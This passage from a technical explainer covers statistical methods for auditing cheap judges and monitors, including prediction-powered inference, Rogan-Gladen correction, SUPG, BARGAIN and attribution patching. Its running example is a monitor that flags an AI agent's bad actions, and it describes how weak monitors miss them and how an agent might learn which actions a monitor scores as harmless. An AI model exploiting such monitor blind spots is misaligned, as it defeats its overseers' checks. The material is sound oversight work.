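If the purpose of review is to fix errors, this may not matter. Park and colleagues were mainly interested in repair, and found that favouring errors that were easy to correct, as well as likely, reduced the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88.1% to 71.6%. A team that wants both repairs and a certificate can split its budget. In the running example, reviewers read all 10,000 flagged actions, and a random draw of 3,000 gives each unflagged action a 0.3% chance of being reviewed, so every action has a positive inclusion probability.

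### Subtracting the judge's average error

The cheap signal can also improve an estimate from a simple random sample. Suppose a language model acting as judge flags 12% of a million answers. Humans check 500 answers drawn at random and find 48 bad (9.6%). The judge had flagged 61 of the same 500 (12.2%), which is 2.6 percentage points too high. Subtracting that error from the judge's overall 12% gives an estimate that 9.4% of the million answers are bad.

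This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. The true failure rate equals the judge's average verdict minus the judge's average error. The judge is cheap enough to run on every answer, which gives its average verdict, and the spot-check estimates its average error. In the example, the result is slightly lower than the 9.6% from the checks alone because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the whole population. That suggests bad answers were slightly overrepresented in the sample, and the method adjusts for this.

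Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance for n checked cases and N others that only the judge has read:

Var(judge's verdict) / N + Var(judge's error) / n.

The first term is negligible when N is very large. The rest depends on how much the judge's errors vary from case to case, so a constant bias does not increase it.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, and the judge raises false alarms on 2% of all cases and misses failures in another 2%. Its error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.04. The true verdicts have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 500 checks, the estimate that combines the judge with the checks has a standard error of √(0.04/500), or 0.89 percentage points, compared with √(0.09/500), or 1.34 points, for the checks alone. Without the judge, the auditor would need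 1,125 checks to get the same standard error.

With a worse judge or rarer failures, the method can make the estimate less precise. If only 0.1% of cases are bad, and the judge catches them all but raises false alarms on another 1% of cases, its errors have about ten times the variance of the true verdicts. The standard error is then more than three times what it would be if the auditor ignored the judge. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) points out that there is no limit to how much worse the basic method can be than ignoring the judge.

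The remedy is to give the judge a weight:

estimate = failure rate in the checked sample + weight × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the checked sample).

A weight of zero ignores the judge, and a weight of one gives the basic method. The best weight, when the unchecked set is very large, is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the true ones divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. The variance of the estimate is then

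Var(true verdict) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. This is never larger than the variance from the checks alone. Statisticians call the tuned version PPI++. In the example with a 10% failure rate, the best weight is 0.78 and the standard error falls a little further, to 0.84 points. In the example with rare failures, the weight shrinks to 0.09, and the judge saves about 9% of the checks instead of multiplying them tenfold.

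Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the tuned method is equivalent in large samples to stratification after the draw. In that calculation, the auditor estimates the failure rate separately among the cases the judge flagged and those it cleared, then averages the two rates, weighted by the known group sizes. A yes-or-no flag therefore doesn't help estimate the miss rate among the 990,000 unflagged actions, because the monitor gave them all the same verdict. The auditor needs the monitor's numerical scores or a second judge.

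### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

The *Rogan-Gladen correction*, from 1978, was originally a tool for medical screening, where an imperfect test also gives a distorted picture of how common a disease is. Let s be the judge's recall, which doctors would call its sensitivity, and let a be its false-alarm rate, the share of good cases that it flags. Medical papers usually report the specificity, which is 1 − a. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will flag a share

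q = s p + a(1 − p)

of all cases. Solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (s − a).

The judge in the example with a 10% failure rate catches 80% of failures and flags 2.2% of good cases. It flags 10% of cases overall, and (10 − 2.2)/(80 − 2.2) is 10%, as it should be. In practice the auditor has to estimate s and a from the checked cases. With 500 of them and a very large unchecked set, the large-sample formulas give these standard errors:

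| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Checks needed to match it without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | 1.34 | 500 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.08 | about 770 |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 0.89 | 1,125 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.84 | about 1,270 |

Rogan-Gladen's weakness is that it divides by s − a, a measure of judge quality known as Youden's J. A judge that guesses has a J of zero, and as J approaches zero, small mistakes in the estimated error rates become large mistakes in the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, even the basic prediction-powered method has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any judge that is better than guessing but not perfect. In their simulations, when the judge was right only 60% of the time on both positive and negative cases, Rogan-Gladen's confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method.

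Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They took three pairs of models with between 414 and 494 votes each, kept 10% of the votes as human labels, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is close to no information. They were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with the basic prediction-powered method and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned one. However, the ordinary formula applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide, so there was little reason to use any of the corrections here.

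Rogan-Gladen's one advantage over prediction-powered inference is that the checked cases need not be a random sample of the population. It requires only that the judge's recall and false-alarm rate be the same in both, so the checked cases can contain a much larger share of failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a model with 50% accuracy and a labelled set whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two accuracies differed. Rogan-Gladen is therefore useful to someone who has an old labelled set and cannot afford a new one. An auditor who draws a fresh random sample from the population satisfies the stricter assumption and can use prediction-powered inference, which gives a tighter estimate.

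Reusing old error rates is also risky, because one model's mistakes may be much harder for a judge to spot than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged answers to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison that applied the same error rates to two models, the corrected result favoured the less accurate one with high confidence.

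*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to test whether the failure rate meets a target, instead of estimating the rate. If the failure rate must be below 5%, a judge with 80% recall and a 2.2% false-alarm rate should flag fewer than about 6.1% of cases. The auditor compares the share of cases the judge actually flags with this adjusted target, allowing for uncertainty in the judge's recall and false-alarm rate.

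Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for Rogan-Gladen to beat using the human labels alone when samples are very large. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad cases must be right more than 85% of the time when half the cases are failures, and about 93% of the time when 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

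*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* made the same comparison with eight models, each judging the answers of the other seven. Only six of the 56 pairs saved any human labels on MMLU-Pro, and none did on a companion benchmark with images, even though the analysis favoured the judges by assuming unlimited verdicts and the best possible mix of correct and incorrect answers in the labelled set. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet the correction needed four times as many labels as plain random checking. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved everything would have been nearly as accurate.

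Judges also cost money to run, so a judge was worth using only if human labels were expensive enough. Across the six pairs, the break-even price of a label ranged from about 9 cents to $21.55.

### When there are few labels

The tuned method is guaranteed to do no worse than the checks alone only if the auditor knows the best weight. In practice the auditor estimates it, usually from the same small labeled sample that supplies the correction, and more judge verdicts cannot make up for a bad estimate. *No Free Lunch* (2025) stresses that the method still relies heavily on those few labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

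*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. When the labelled set is small, the software also moves the estimated weight towards a more stable value. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human verdicts is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the worked example, which was wrong on 4% of cases, scores about 0.6. The judge that caught every rare failure but raised ten false alarms per failure scores only 0.09.

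Another approach accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a plausible range based on the labelled cases. On real data sets of toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned prediction-powered method and similar ones. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, if the permitted range is wrong, the estimate can stay biased no matter how much data is collected. When failures are rare, this bias comes mainly from misjudging the false-alarm rate. The method may still suit someone comparing models, but a certificate must state its probability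 of error, and a bias of unknown size makes that probability unreliable.

The tuned method has a more basic problem when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 500 contains no failures about 61% of the time. The estimated covariance between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is then zero, and so are the weight, the estimated failure rate and its standard error. The method's usual interval shrinks to a single point, as the textbook interval does after a sample with no failures. For a certificate about rare misses, the auditor should use an exact bound or a betting bound instead.

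### The most a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts and labels drawn at random, and a slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores.

The reason is that, with unlimited judge verdicts, the best possible correction makes each human label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation, so doubling a label's value requires a ρ² of one half. A judge that is wrong as often as the model fails cannot have a ρ² above one half. It gets closest when the model rarely fails and the judge catches every failure, with one false alarm per failure. If the model fails 10% of the time, such a judge makes each label worth 1.8. The judge in the worked example makes each label worth about 2.5.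 The theorem does not apply to that judge because it was wrong on only 4% of cases, while the model failed on 10%.

In experiments on the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that model judges cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than a factor of two only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. The 2026 results fit this pattern. The most useful pairing in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, and even there, each ground-truth label used with the Rogan-Gladen estimator was only as informative as 1.45 labels used without the judge.

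Oversight of rare misbehaviour usually falls within the limit, because a monitor can easily make more mistakes than there are bad actions. In the running example, the monitor raised 9,600 false alarms and caught 400 bad actions. Any bad action it missed adds one to both its mistakes and the agent's bad actions, so the mistakes outnumber the bad actions by 9,200 regardless of how many it missed.

The theorem does not limit how many checks an auditor can save by choosing better cases to check. In the example with high-score and low-score groups, using Neyman allocation to decide how many cases to check in each group would save two thirds of the checks, while using the groups only to adjust the estimate after a random draw would save about 1%. When failures are rare, the cheap signal is therefore much more useful for choosing cases than for correcting the estimate, provided its ranking is roughly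 right.

Gao and colleagues combine the two uses in a single procedure. It first audits cases at a constant rate until it has about 30 human labels. It then sends each new case to human review with probability proportional to how uncertain the human verdict seems, given the judges' outputs. This is Neyman's rule applied case by case, subject to the minimum probability and an overall budget. The procedure re-estimates the uncertainty as labels arrive, weights each label by its inverse probability, and uses the judges' outputs on every case to reduce the variance. Betting bounds keep the result valid whenever the auditor stops.

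On Chatbot Arena data, the procedure needed about 870 human labels on average to narrow its interval to 10 percentage points, while the strongest competing method needed about 1,100. Many of the 870 are needed because the procedure lets the auditor stop at any time. An auditor who fixed the sample size in advance could get a 95% interval of the same width from at most about 385 random labels, using the textbook formula and no judge.

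## Bounding what a weak monitor misses

A monitor can have a very low miss rate and still miss most of the bad actions. In the running example, the auditor checks 3,000 unflagged actions, finds none bad, and certifies that fewer than 0.1% of the 990,000 unflagged actions are bad. There could still be up to 988 misses, more than twice the 400 bad actions the monitor caught. Recall would then be 400 out of 1,388, or 29%, which is the highest recall the auditor can certify from this sample.

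### From miss rate to recall

Reviewers read every flagged action, so the 400 is exact and the only unknown is the number of misses, M. Recall is 400/(400 + M), and any certified upper limit on M gives a lower limit on recall with the same delta. To certify a recall of R, the auditor must show that M is at most 400(1 − R)/R. With delta at 5%, the hypergeometric bound gives these sample sizes:

| Recall to certify | Misses allowed | Clean checks needed |
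|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | about 7,400 |
| 80% | 100 | about 28,900 |
| 90% | 44 | about 63,800 |
| 95% | 21 | about 126,000 |
| 99% | 4 | about 446,000 |

Certifying 90% recall therefore takes about 21 times as many checks as certifying a miss rate below 0.1%. The miss rate is the fraction of unflagged actions that are bad, and nearly all unflagged actions are harmless. Recall is the fraction of the few bad actions that the monitor flags. If the agent took another million harmless actions and the monitor flagged none of them, the miss rate would halve and recall would stay the same.

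Certified recall also depends on how many bad actions the monitor has caught. After 3,000 clean checks, a monitor that had caught 40 bad actions would have a certified recall of 4%, and one that had caught 4,000 would have 80%.

A monitor's recall has to be well above the target for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true recall is 95%, there are 21 misses, and a sample of 63,800 has only a 25% chance of containing none of them. An auditor who expects a few misses should plan a larger sample and allow some misses in it.

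When a team catches more bad actions, it needs fewer random checks to certify a given recall. Suppose, as in the earlier example of sampling within groups, that 900 of 990 misses are among the 90,000 unflagged actions with fairly high scores. If the team lowers the alarm threshold and reviews those too, it will have caught 1,300 bad actions. Recall would then be at least 90% if the remaining 900,000 actions contained no more than 144 misses, which the team could certify with about 18,400 random checks that found none. But the team would first have to review the 90,000 newly flagged actions, and because 90 misses would remain, a sample of 18,400 would contain none of them only about one time in six.

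### The elusion test

Lawyers face the same problem when they have to hand over the relevant documents from a large collection. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, lawyers read the ones it ranks highest, and their decisions retrain the software. If they stop too early, they can miss relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) notes that courts have sanctioned parties for failing to meet their stated targets.

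Many teams use an elusion test to decide whether to stop reviewing documents. They read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate what share are relevant. This share, called elusion, corresponds to a monitor's miss rate. In the strictest version of the test, called "accept on zero", the team stops only if the sample contains no relevant documents.

Low elusion has the same weakness as a low miss rate. If 1,000 of a million documents are relevant, a search that finds none of them has an elusion of 0.1%.

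Teams often make things worse by repeating the test. If the sample contains a relevant document, they use the sample as training data, continue the review and later draw another sample. Lewis and colleagues point out that this has the same bias as extending a sample until it passes. Converting each elusion estimate into a recall estimate does not remove the bias.

One method certifies recall directly. Before the review, a separate group of people labels random documents until it has found a chosen number of relevant ones, which form a test set. The review can then proceed in any order, and it stops once it has found a fixed number of the documents in the test set. That number is high enough that a review with recall still below the target would have at most a 5% chance of reaching it.

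For a recall of 80%, these are some of the stopping points:

| Relevant documents in the test set | Number the review must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

If a team stops after finding 40 of 50 test documents (80%), true recall will be below 80% about 58% of the time. Waiting until it has found 45 reduces that risk to just under 5%. Repeated testing introduces no bias because the stopping point depends on a single number that the team fixed in advance.

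A small test set takes little work to build but usually makes the review run longer than necessary. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of news articles on nine topics, drawing 100 random test sets of each size. On one topic, the longest review with 14 test documents was 14 times as long as the longest with 30. Adding a few test documents can even lengthen the review. A set of 21 was usually worse than a set of 14 because the review must still find every document in it, while a set of 22 allows one to be missed. If the rule requires finding every test document, one wrongly labelled document can keep the review going until almost everything has been read.

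An auditor can set a monitor's alarm threshold in the same way. The auditor draws actions at random from the full million, has reviewers judge them until they have found 50 bad ones, and lowers the threshold until the monitor flags 45 of the 50. But if 500 of the million actions are bad, finding 50 takes about 100,000 checks. Finding 14 takes about 28,000, and the monitor must then flag all 14 for the auditor to certify 80% recall. That is close to the 28,900 clean checks in the first table, because both methods need enough checks to make finding a miss likely if recall is too low.

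### Choosing a threshold from the same checks

Lowering the alarm threshold never reduces recall, so the rule above needs no correction for the number of thresholds considered. Precision and the miss rate can rise or fall as the threshold drops, so an auditor who tests many thresholds and keeps the best one by either measure has a harder problem.

A bound that is valid for a threshold chosen in advance is not valid for one chosen based on its test results. Suppose an auditor tries 20 thresholds, looking for the one that flags the fewest actions while keeping the miss rate below 0.1%, and the true miss rate is just above 0.1% at all of them. If the auditor tests each threshold on its own sample with delta at 5%, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing them all on one shared sample makes the results correlated, which lowers that chance, but it can still be well above 5%.

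The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one sample and certify it on a second, fresh sample. The auditor tests only one threshold on the second sample, so that test can use all of delta. However, the labels from the first sample do not count towards the certificate, and if the chosen threshold fails, the auditor cannot test another on the second sample.

A *union bound* lets the auditor test every threshold on the same sample. The chance that at least one test goes wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the auditor divides delta by the number of thresholds. With a delta of 5% and 20 thresholds, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of error, and certifying a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 5,990 clean checks, compared with 2,995 for a single threshold. With 100 thresholds it takes about 7,600.

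The auditor doesn't have to divide delta among the thresholds if she tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. In this example, the natural order starts with the lowest threshold, which flags the most actions, and works upwards. Each test uses the full 5%, and the auditor keeps the last threshold that passed.

To see why this is valid, suppose the seventh threshold is the first in the order whose true miss rate is too high. The auditor can certify a bad threshold only if the seventh passes its test, which has a chance of at most 5%. If it fails, the auditor stops at the sixth, which meets the target, and doesn't test the later ones. If an earlier threshold fails by bad luck, the auditor ends up with a lower threshold than necessary, which wastes reviewers' time but doesn't produce a false certificate.

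The order must not depend on the labels. The search works best when quality changes steadily along the order, because one failed test ends the search even if later thresholds are good. An auditor can decide in advance to continue past one failure, but must then run each test at half the original delta.

The general scheme is called *learn then test*. In the learning stage, the team builds the monitor and lists candidate settings, such as combinations of a prompt, the number of times the monitor reads each transcript and an alarm threshold. In the testing stage, the auditor tests the hypothesis that each setting's error rate is above the limit. The auditor does this by calculating a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the error rate were exactly at the limit. For a sample of n with no errors and a limit of 0.1%, the p-value is 0.999^n.

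The auditor then applies any procedure that keeps the chance of even one false rejection below delta, such as a union bound or testing the settings in a fixed order. With probability at least 1 − delta, every setting that passes meets the target, so the team can choose the cheapest one without a further correction. This approach is useful when the settings have no natural order from safe to risky.

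### SUPG

*Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan et al., 2020) introduced SUPG, an influential system for choosing thresholds. In one of its first uses, biology researchers at Stanford wanted to find at least 90% of the frames that showed a hummingbird in about nine months of video of flowering bushes. The video had some 1.4 billion frames, and hummingbirds appeared in fewer than 0.1% of them.

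A user of SUPG supplies a cheap model that gives every record a score (the *proxy*), an expensive source of correct labels (the *oracle*), a limit on the number of labels, and an acceptable probability of failure. The user also sets a target for either precision or recall, and SUPG tries to make the other as high as possible. It works as follows:

1. The cheap model scores every record.
2. SUPG draws records for labelling, with probabilities based mostly on the square root of the score. It mixes in some uniform sampling in case the scores are misleading.
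3. The oracle labels the sample, and SUPG reweights the labels to correct for the unequal probabilities.
4. SUPG chooses a threshold and returns every record above it, plus any matching records it found in the sample.

For a recall target, SUPG requires a higher recall in the sample than the user asked for, to allow for sampling error. For a precision target, it first uses half the labels to estimate how many matching records exist. This rules out thresholds so low that they could not meet the target even if every matching record scored above them. It then calculates a lower bound on precision at many of the remaining thresholds, using a union bound to divide the failure probability among them, and picks the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target.

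Earlier systems did not account for sampling error and used whichever threshold met the target in the sample. Kang and colleagues found that this approach missed a 90% target in up to 75 of 100 trials, and precision or recall sometimes fell to around 20%. In their tests, SUPG missed the target no more often than its stated failure probability allowed.

However, SUPG's guarantee relies on the central limit theorem. Zeighami and colleagues found that SUPG failed too often on one of its original data sets, OntoNotes, when the user allowed only a small chance of failure. SUPG's failure rate of more than 75%, mentioned earlier, came from a data set they had deliberately altered. They took 50,000 images, of which 50 showed hummingbirds, and relabelled 100 images as hummingbirds, choosing images with neighbouring scores. In one version, these were the 100 images with the lowest scores.

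That is an unusual data set for image search, but an auditor of a weak monitor should worry about it most, because it corresponds to a group of bad actions that the monitor rates as harmless.

### BARGAIN

BARGAIN, the system by Zeighami and colleagues mentioned earlier, has guarantees that hold at any sample size. It lets users set a target for precision, recall or accuracy. An accuracy target applies when the cheap model answers the records it is confident about and the expensive model answers the rest. With a 90% target, for example, at least 90% of the combined answers must match what the expensive model would have answered.

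For a precision target, BARGAIN usually uses 20 candidate thresholds, spaced so that each lets through another 5% of the records. It begins with the highest-scoring 5% and labels records drawn at random from that group. After each label, it updates the betting test described earlier. Once the test certifies the target, BARGAIN moves to the top 10%, reusing its earlier labels, and continues to lower thresholds. When the labels run out, it returns the last threshold that passed.

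The betting test lets BARGAIN check the result after every label, and the fixed order lets it use the full delta at every threshold. The sampling is *adaptive* because BARGAIN collects as many labels as each threshold needs and none for records that score below the threshold it is testing.

Accuracy targets work similarly, but without a fixed limit on labels. BARGAIN stops testing a threshold when the result looks too close to the target to settle with few labels. It also counts records sent to the expensive model as correct by definition, which lowers the accuracy the cheap model needs. If the overall target is 90% and the cheap model handles half the records, it needs to be right on only 80% of them.

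Zeighami and colleagues tested BARGAIN on eight data sets, four of them from SUPG's evaluation. The other four used GPT-4o-mini as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the expensive one, on tasks such as deciding whether a court opinion reversed a lower court's ruling. The target was 90%, and the allowed failure probability was 10%.

For accuracy targets, BARGAIN avoided about 65% of the expensive calls on average and SUPG about 35%, which is where the figure of up to 86% more calls avoided comes from. The gains varied a lot. On a task about film scripts, SUPG avoided 1.5% of calls, while BARGAIN avoided 11% with a separate threshold for each answer and none with a single threshold.

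The results for precision targets show which parts of the method mattered. These are the average recalls across the eight data sets, with 400 labels each:

| Method | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample, Hoeffding's inequality, union bound | 22.1% |
| Uniform sample, Hoeffding's inequality, fixed order | 22.1% |
| Uniform sample, betting test, fixed order | 29.3% |
| Adaptive sample, betting test, fixed order (BARGAIN) | 78.4% |
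| SUPG | 52.1% |

Testing in a fixed order made almost no difference by itself, and the betting test helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came from choosing useful items to label. On the hummingbird images, a uniform sample of 400 contains a hummingbird less than half the time. The betting test found 1% of the hummingbirds with uniform sampling and all of them with adaptive sampling.

### Why recall is hard to guarantee when bad cases are rare

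These methods are less helpful for recall targets, which matter most in oversight. If human reviewers read everything the monitor flags, false alarms only waste their time, so the team mainly needs to know how many bad actions the monitor missed.

BARGAIN's basic method for recall draws a uniform sample and checks how many of the bad cases in it score above the threshold. The method is valid at any sample size, but when bad cases are rare, the sample contains almost none to check. Zeighami and colleagues prove that this weakness applies to any method that samples high-scoring records at least as often as low-scoring ones and then chooses a single threshold.

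For example, 50 of the 50,000 images in the hummingbird dataset show hummingbirds. Each label has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on one of the 50 lowest-scoring images, so there is at least a 67% chance that 400 labels all miss them. When they do, the labels would be the same even if all 50 of those images showed hummingbirds too. If they did, any threshold above their scores would find at most half of the hummingbirds.

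A method that guarantees a higher recall for every possible data set has to protect against this possibility, and the only way is to set the threshold so low that it returns nearly everything. In general, if a share b of the records is positive, the method makes k draws, and the recall target is at least 50%, precision will be no better than about b with probability at least

(1 − b)^k − delta.

For the hummingbirds, with delta at 10%, this is 57%. The result no longer limits precision once (1 − b)^k falls to delta, which takes about 2,300 labels here and about 230,000 for a much rarer problem, such as one bad action in 100,000.

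Zeighami and colleagues relax the guarantee to get useful results from fewer labels. The relaxed guarantee ignores positives in regions of the score range where they make up less than a minimum share of the records, 2% by default. BARGAIN uses half its labels and half of delta to find where the sparse region ends, and the rest to certify recall above that point.

The effect was largest on the three data sets with the fewest positives. The last three columns give precision at a recall target of 90%:

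| Data set | Positives | Full guarantee | Relaxed guarantee | SUPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (hummingbirds) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 97.8% | 90.3% |
| OntoNotes | 2% | 2.5% | 28.0% | 13.2% (missed the target) |
| TACRED | 2% | 2.4% | 22.0% | 11.1% |

With the full guarantee, precision was about equal to the share of positives, so the method was returning almost every record. The relaxed version had far higher precision and still reached the recall target, because few of the positives in these data sets had low scores. When Zeighami and colleagues raised the minimum share to 5% on OntoNotes, the method began to miss the target too often, though usually only slightly.

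The relaxation can exclude many of the bad actions a weak monitor misses. In the example with two groups of unflagged actions, 1% of the high-score group and 0.01% of the low-score group were bad. Both rates are below the default of 2%, so a relaxed certificate could leave out all 990 misses. It would still be valid, since it guarantees high recall only where bad actions are fairly common. The relaxation is especially risky if the agent can learn which actions the monitor scores as harmless.

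An auditor who cannot accept that assumption has to check a much larger sample or make a weaker claim. The weaker claim can still be useful if it is stated as a count. "At most 988 bad actions went unflagged" and "the miss rate is below 0.1%" both follow from the same 3,000 clean checks, but the first is harder to mistake for high recall.

### Possible and achieved savings

A valid guarantee can also be so cautious that it wastes most of what the cheap signal offers. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, measured this waste for four systems that combine a cheap model with an expensive one. They had the expensive model label every document in ten tasks, about 254,000 in total. From these labels, they calculated the largest share of expensive calls that each system could have avoided at a given accuracy by using the cheap model's scores. They call this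 share *cascadeability*. The *realization gap* is the difference between it and the share the system actually avoided.

The most informative comparison is between BARGAIN and LOTUS, a system based on SUPG's sampling and large-sample bounds. Their possible savings were within two percentage points of each other on every task. With a 95% accuracy target and a 5% failure probability, LOTUS avoided 83% of expensive calls on average and BARGAIN avoided 49%.

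In return, BARGAIN was more dependable on difficult tasks. It met the target in at least 97 of 100 runs on every task. LOTUS met it in only 87 of 100 runs on a task about legal contracts, a 13% failure rate when at most 5% was permitted. On that task, LOTUS avoided 82% of expensive calls and BARGAIN avoided 11%. LOTUS's overall success rate was still 98.2%, because it met the target in every run on eight of the other nine tasks.

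The study probably overstates how much BARGAIN's guarantee costs. Hou and colleagues adapted BARGAIN to use two thresholds, one for accepting documents and one for rejecting them, and required the two to be symmetric, which they acknowledge may have ruled out better combinations. As they describe it, their version also required 95% accuracy on the cheap model's own answers, whereas the original also counts documents sent to the expensive model toward the accuracy target. BARGAIN's average accuracy was 98.6%, well above the user's target.

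Avoiding expensive calls does not always save money either. Task Cascade, which has a language model design a series of easier questions to ask first, avoided 79% of the expensive calls on average. But designing and testing those questions made the whole process cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as sending every document to the expensive model.

Accuracy is also a poor target when bad cases are rare. If 1,388 of the million actions in the running example were bad, a monitor that flagged nothing would still classify 99.86% of them correctly. Hou and colleagues found a milder form of this problem on tasks where they varied the share of positive documents. When only 10% were positive, the systems' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, differed by more than 20 percentage points, even though the accuracy of LOTUS and BARGAIN remained stable as the share varied.

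SUPG and BARGAIN also need the scores of all records before they can start sampling, which is a problem for a monitor that must decide about each action as it happens. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) adapts SUPG to data that arrive in batches. The new version, SUPG-IT, updates two thresholds as labels accumulate. It rejects records below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and can send those in between to the expensive model. The lower threshold controls recall and the upper one controls precision, so the user can set targets for both.

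SUPG-IT still uses SUPG's large-sample bounds. To avoid sending too many records to the expensive model, it also limits how far it adjusts its targets. It can run on many computers at once, each choosing its own thresholds, but their chances of failure add up. With ten computers, each would need a delta of 0.5% to keep the overall chance of failure to at most 5%.

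## Bounding the errors of attribution estimates

A team overseeing an agent can often tolerate some missed actions if it knows how few there are. An interpretability researcher looking for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour usually can't tolerate even a few misses, because overlooking one component with a large effect can make the whole explanation wrong. The researcher therefore needs a bound on the largest missed effect, which a low miss rate does not provide.

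### The exact effect and the estimate

*Activation patching* is the expensive check. In an example from Kramár and colleagues, a model reads that the city is Barcelona and completes the country as Spain. A reference prompt has Beijing and China instead. The researcher runs the model on the Barcelona prompt but replaces one neuron's activation with the value it had on the Beijing prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and sees how much less likely "Spain" has become. If L is the negative logarithm of that word's probability, the effect of node n is

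I(n) = L(run with n replaced) − L(normal run).

A *node* here is one component at one position in the prompt. If replacing it halves the probability of "Spain", its effect is 0.69. Researchers who study many pairs of prompts average the effect over the pairs and usually rank nodes by its absolute value. Measuring the effects takes a separate run of the model for each node on each pair.

Attribution patching, the cheap signal, assumes that L changes in a straight line as the activation moves from its normal value to its reference value:

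estimate of I(n) = (reference value of n − normal value of n) × gradient of L with respect to n.

If a neuron's activation is 2 on the normal prompt and 5 on the reference prompt, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. Two forward passes give the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass gives the gradients. These three passes are enough to compute the estimate for every node in the model.

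### Two ways to miss a large effect

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of estimates that are far too small. The first is saturated attention. Attention weights between 0 and 1 set how much each position in a transformer draws on the others. They are computed from scores through an S-shaped curve, whose slope is almost zero near either end. Suppose a score of 6 gives an attention weight of 0.998, and patching lowers the score to −2, where the weight is 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of only 0.02.

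The second cause is cancellation. A node can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. An estimate that overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10% puts it at −0.99, which makes the estimated total 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* is a version of attribution patching with a remedy for each problem. For attention, it recomputes the S-shaped step exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after, which takes less than two extra forward passes. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, the attention remedy accounted for most of the improvement among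 attention nodes. The cancellation remedy raised the estimates for three neurons that had been badly underestimated. Two of these had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect, so its underestimate must have had another cause.

Neither remedy guarantees that no large effect remains hidden, and patching the nodes at the top of the ranked list exposes only false alarms.

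### Why checking single nodes is hopeless

A researcher can bound the number of unlisted nodes with large effects by patching a random sample of them. Suppose the researcher patches 3,000 of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron nodes at random and finds no large effect. By the zero-failure bound, with delta at 5%, fewer than 0.1% of the nodes have large effects, but that could still be nearly 2.7 million nodes. To rule out even a single one with the same confidence, the researcher would have to patch 95% of the nodes, or nearly 2.6 billion.

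The sample is uninformative because each run concerns one node. Kramár and colleagues get much more from each run by patching many nodes at once:

1. Draw a random subset of nodes, including each with a small probability such as 1%. Replace all of them in a single run and record the change in L.
2. Repeat this many times with fresh subsets. For a set of prompts, draw a new pair each time.
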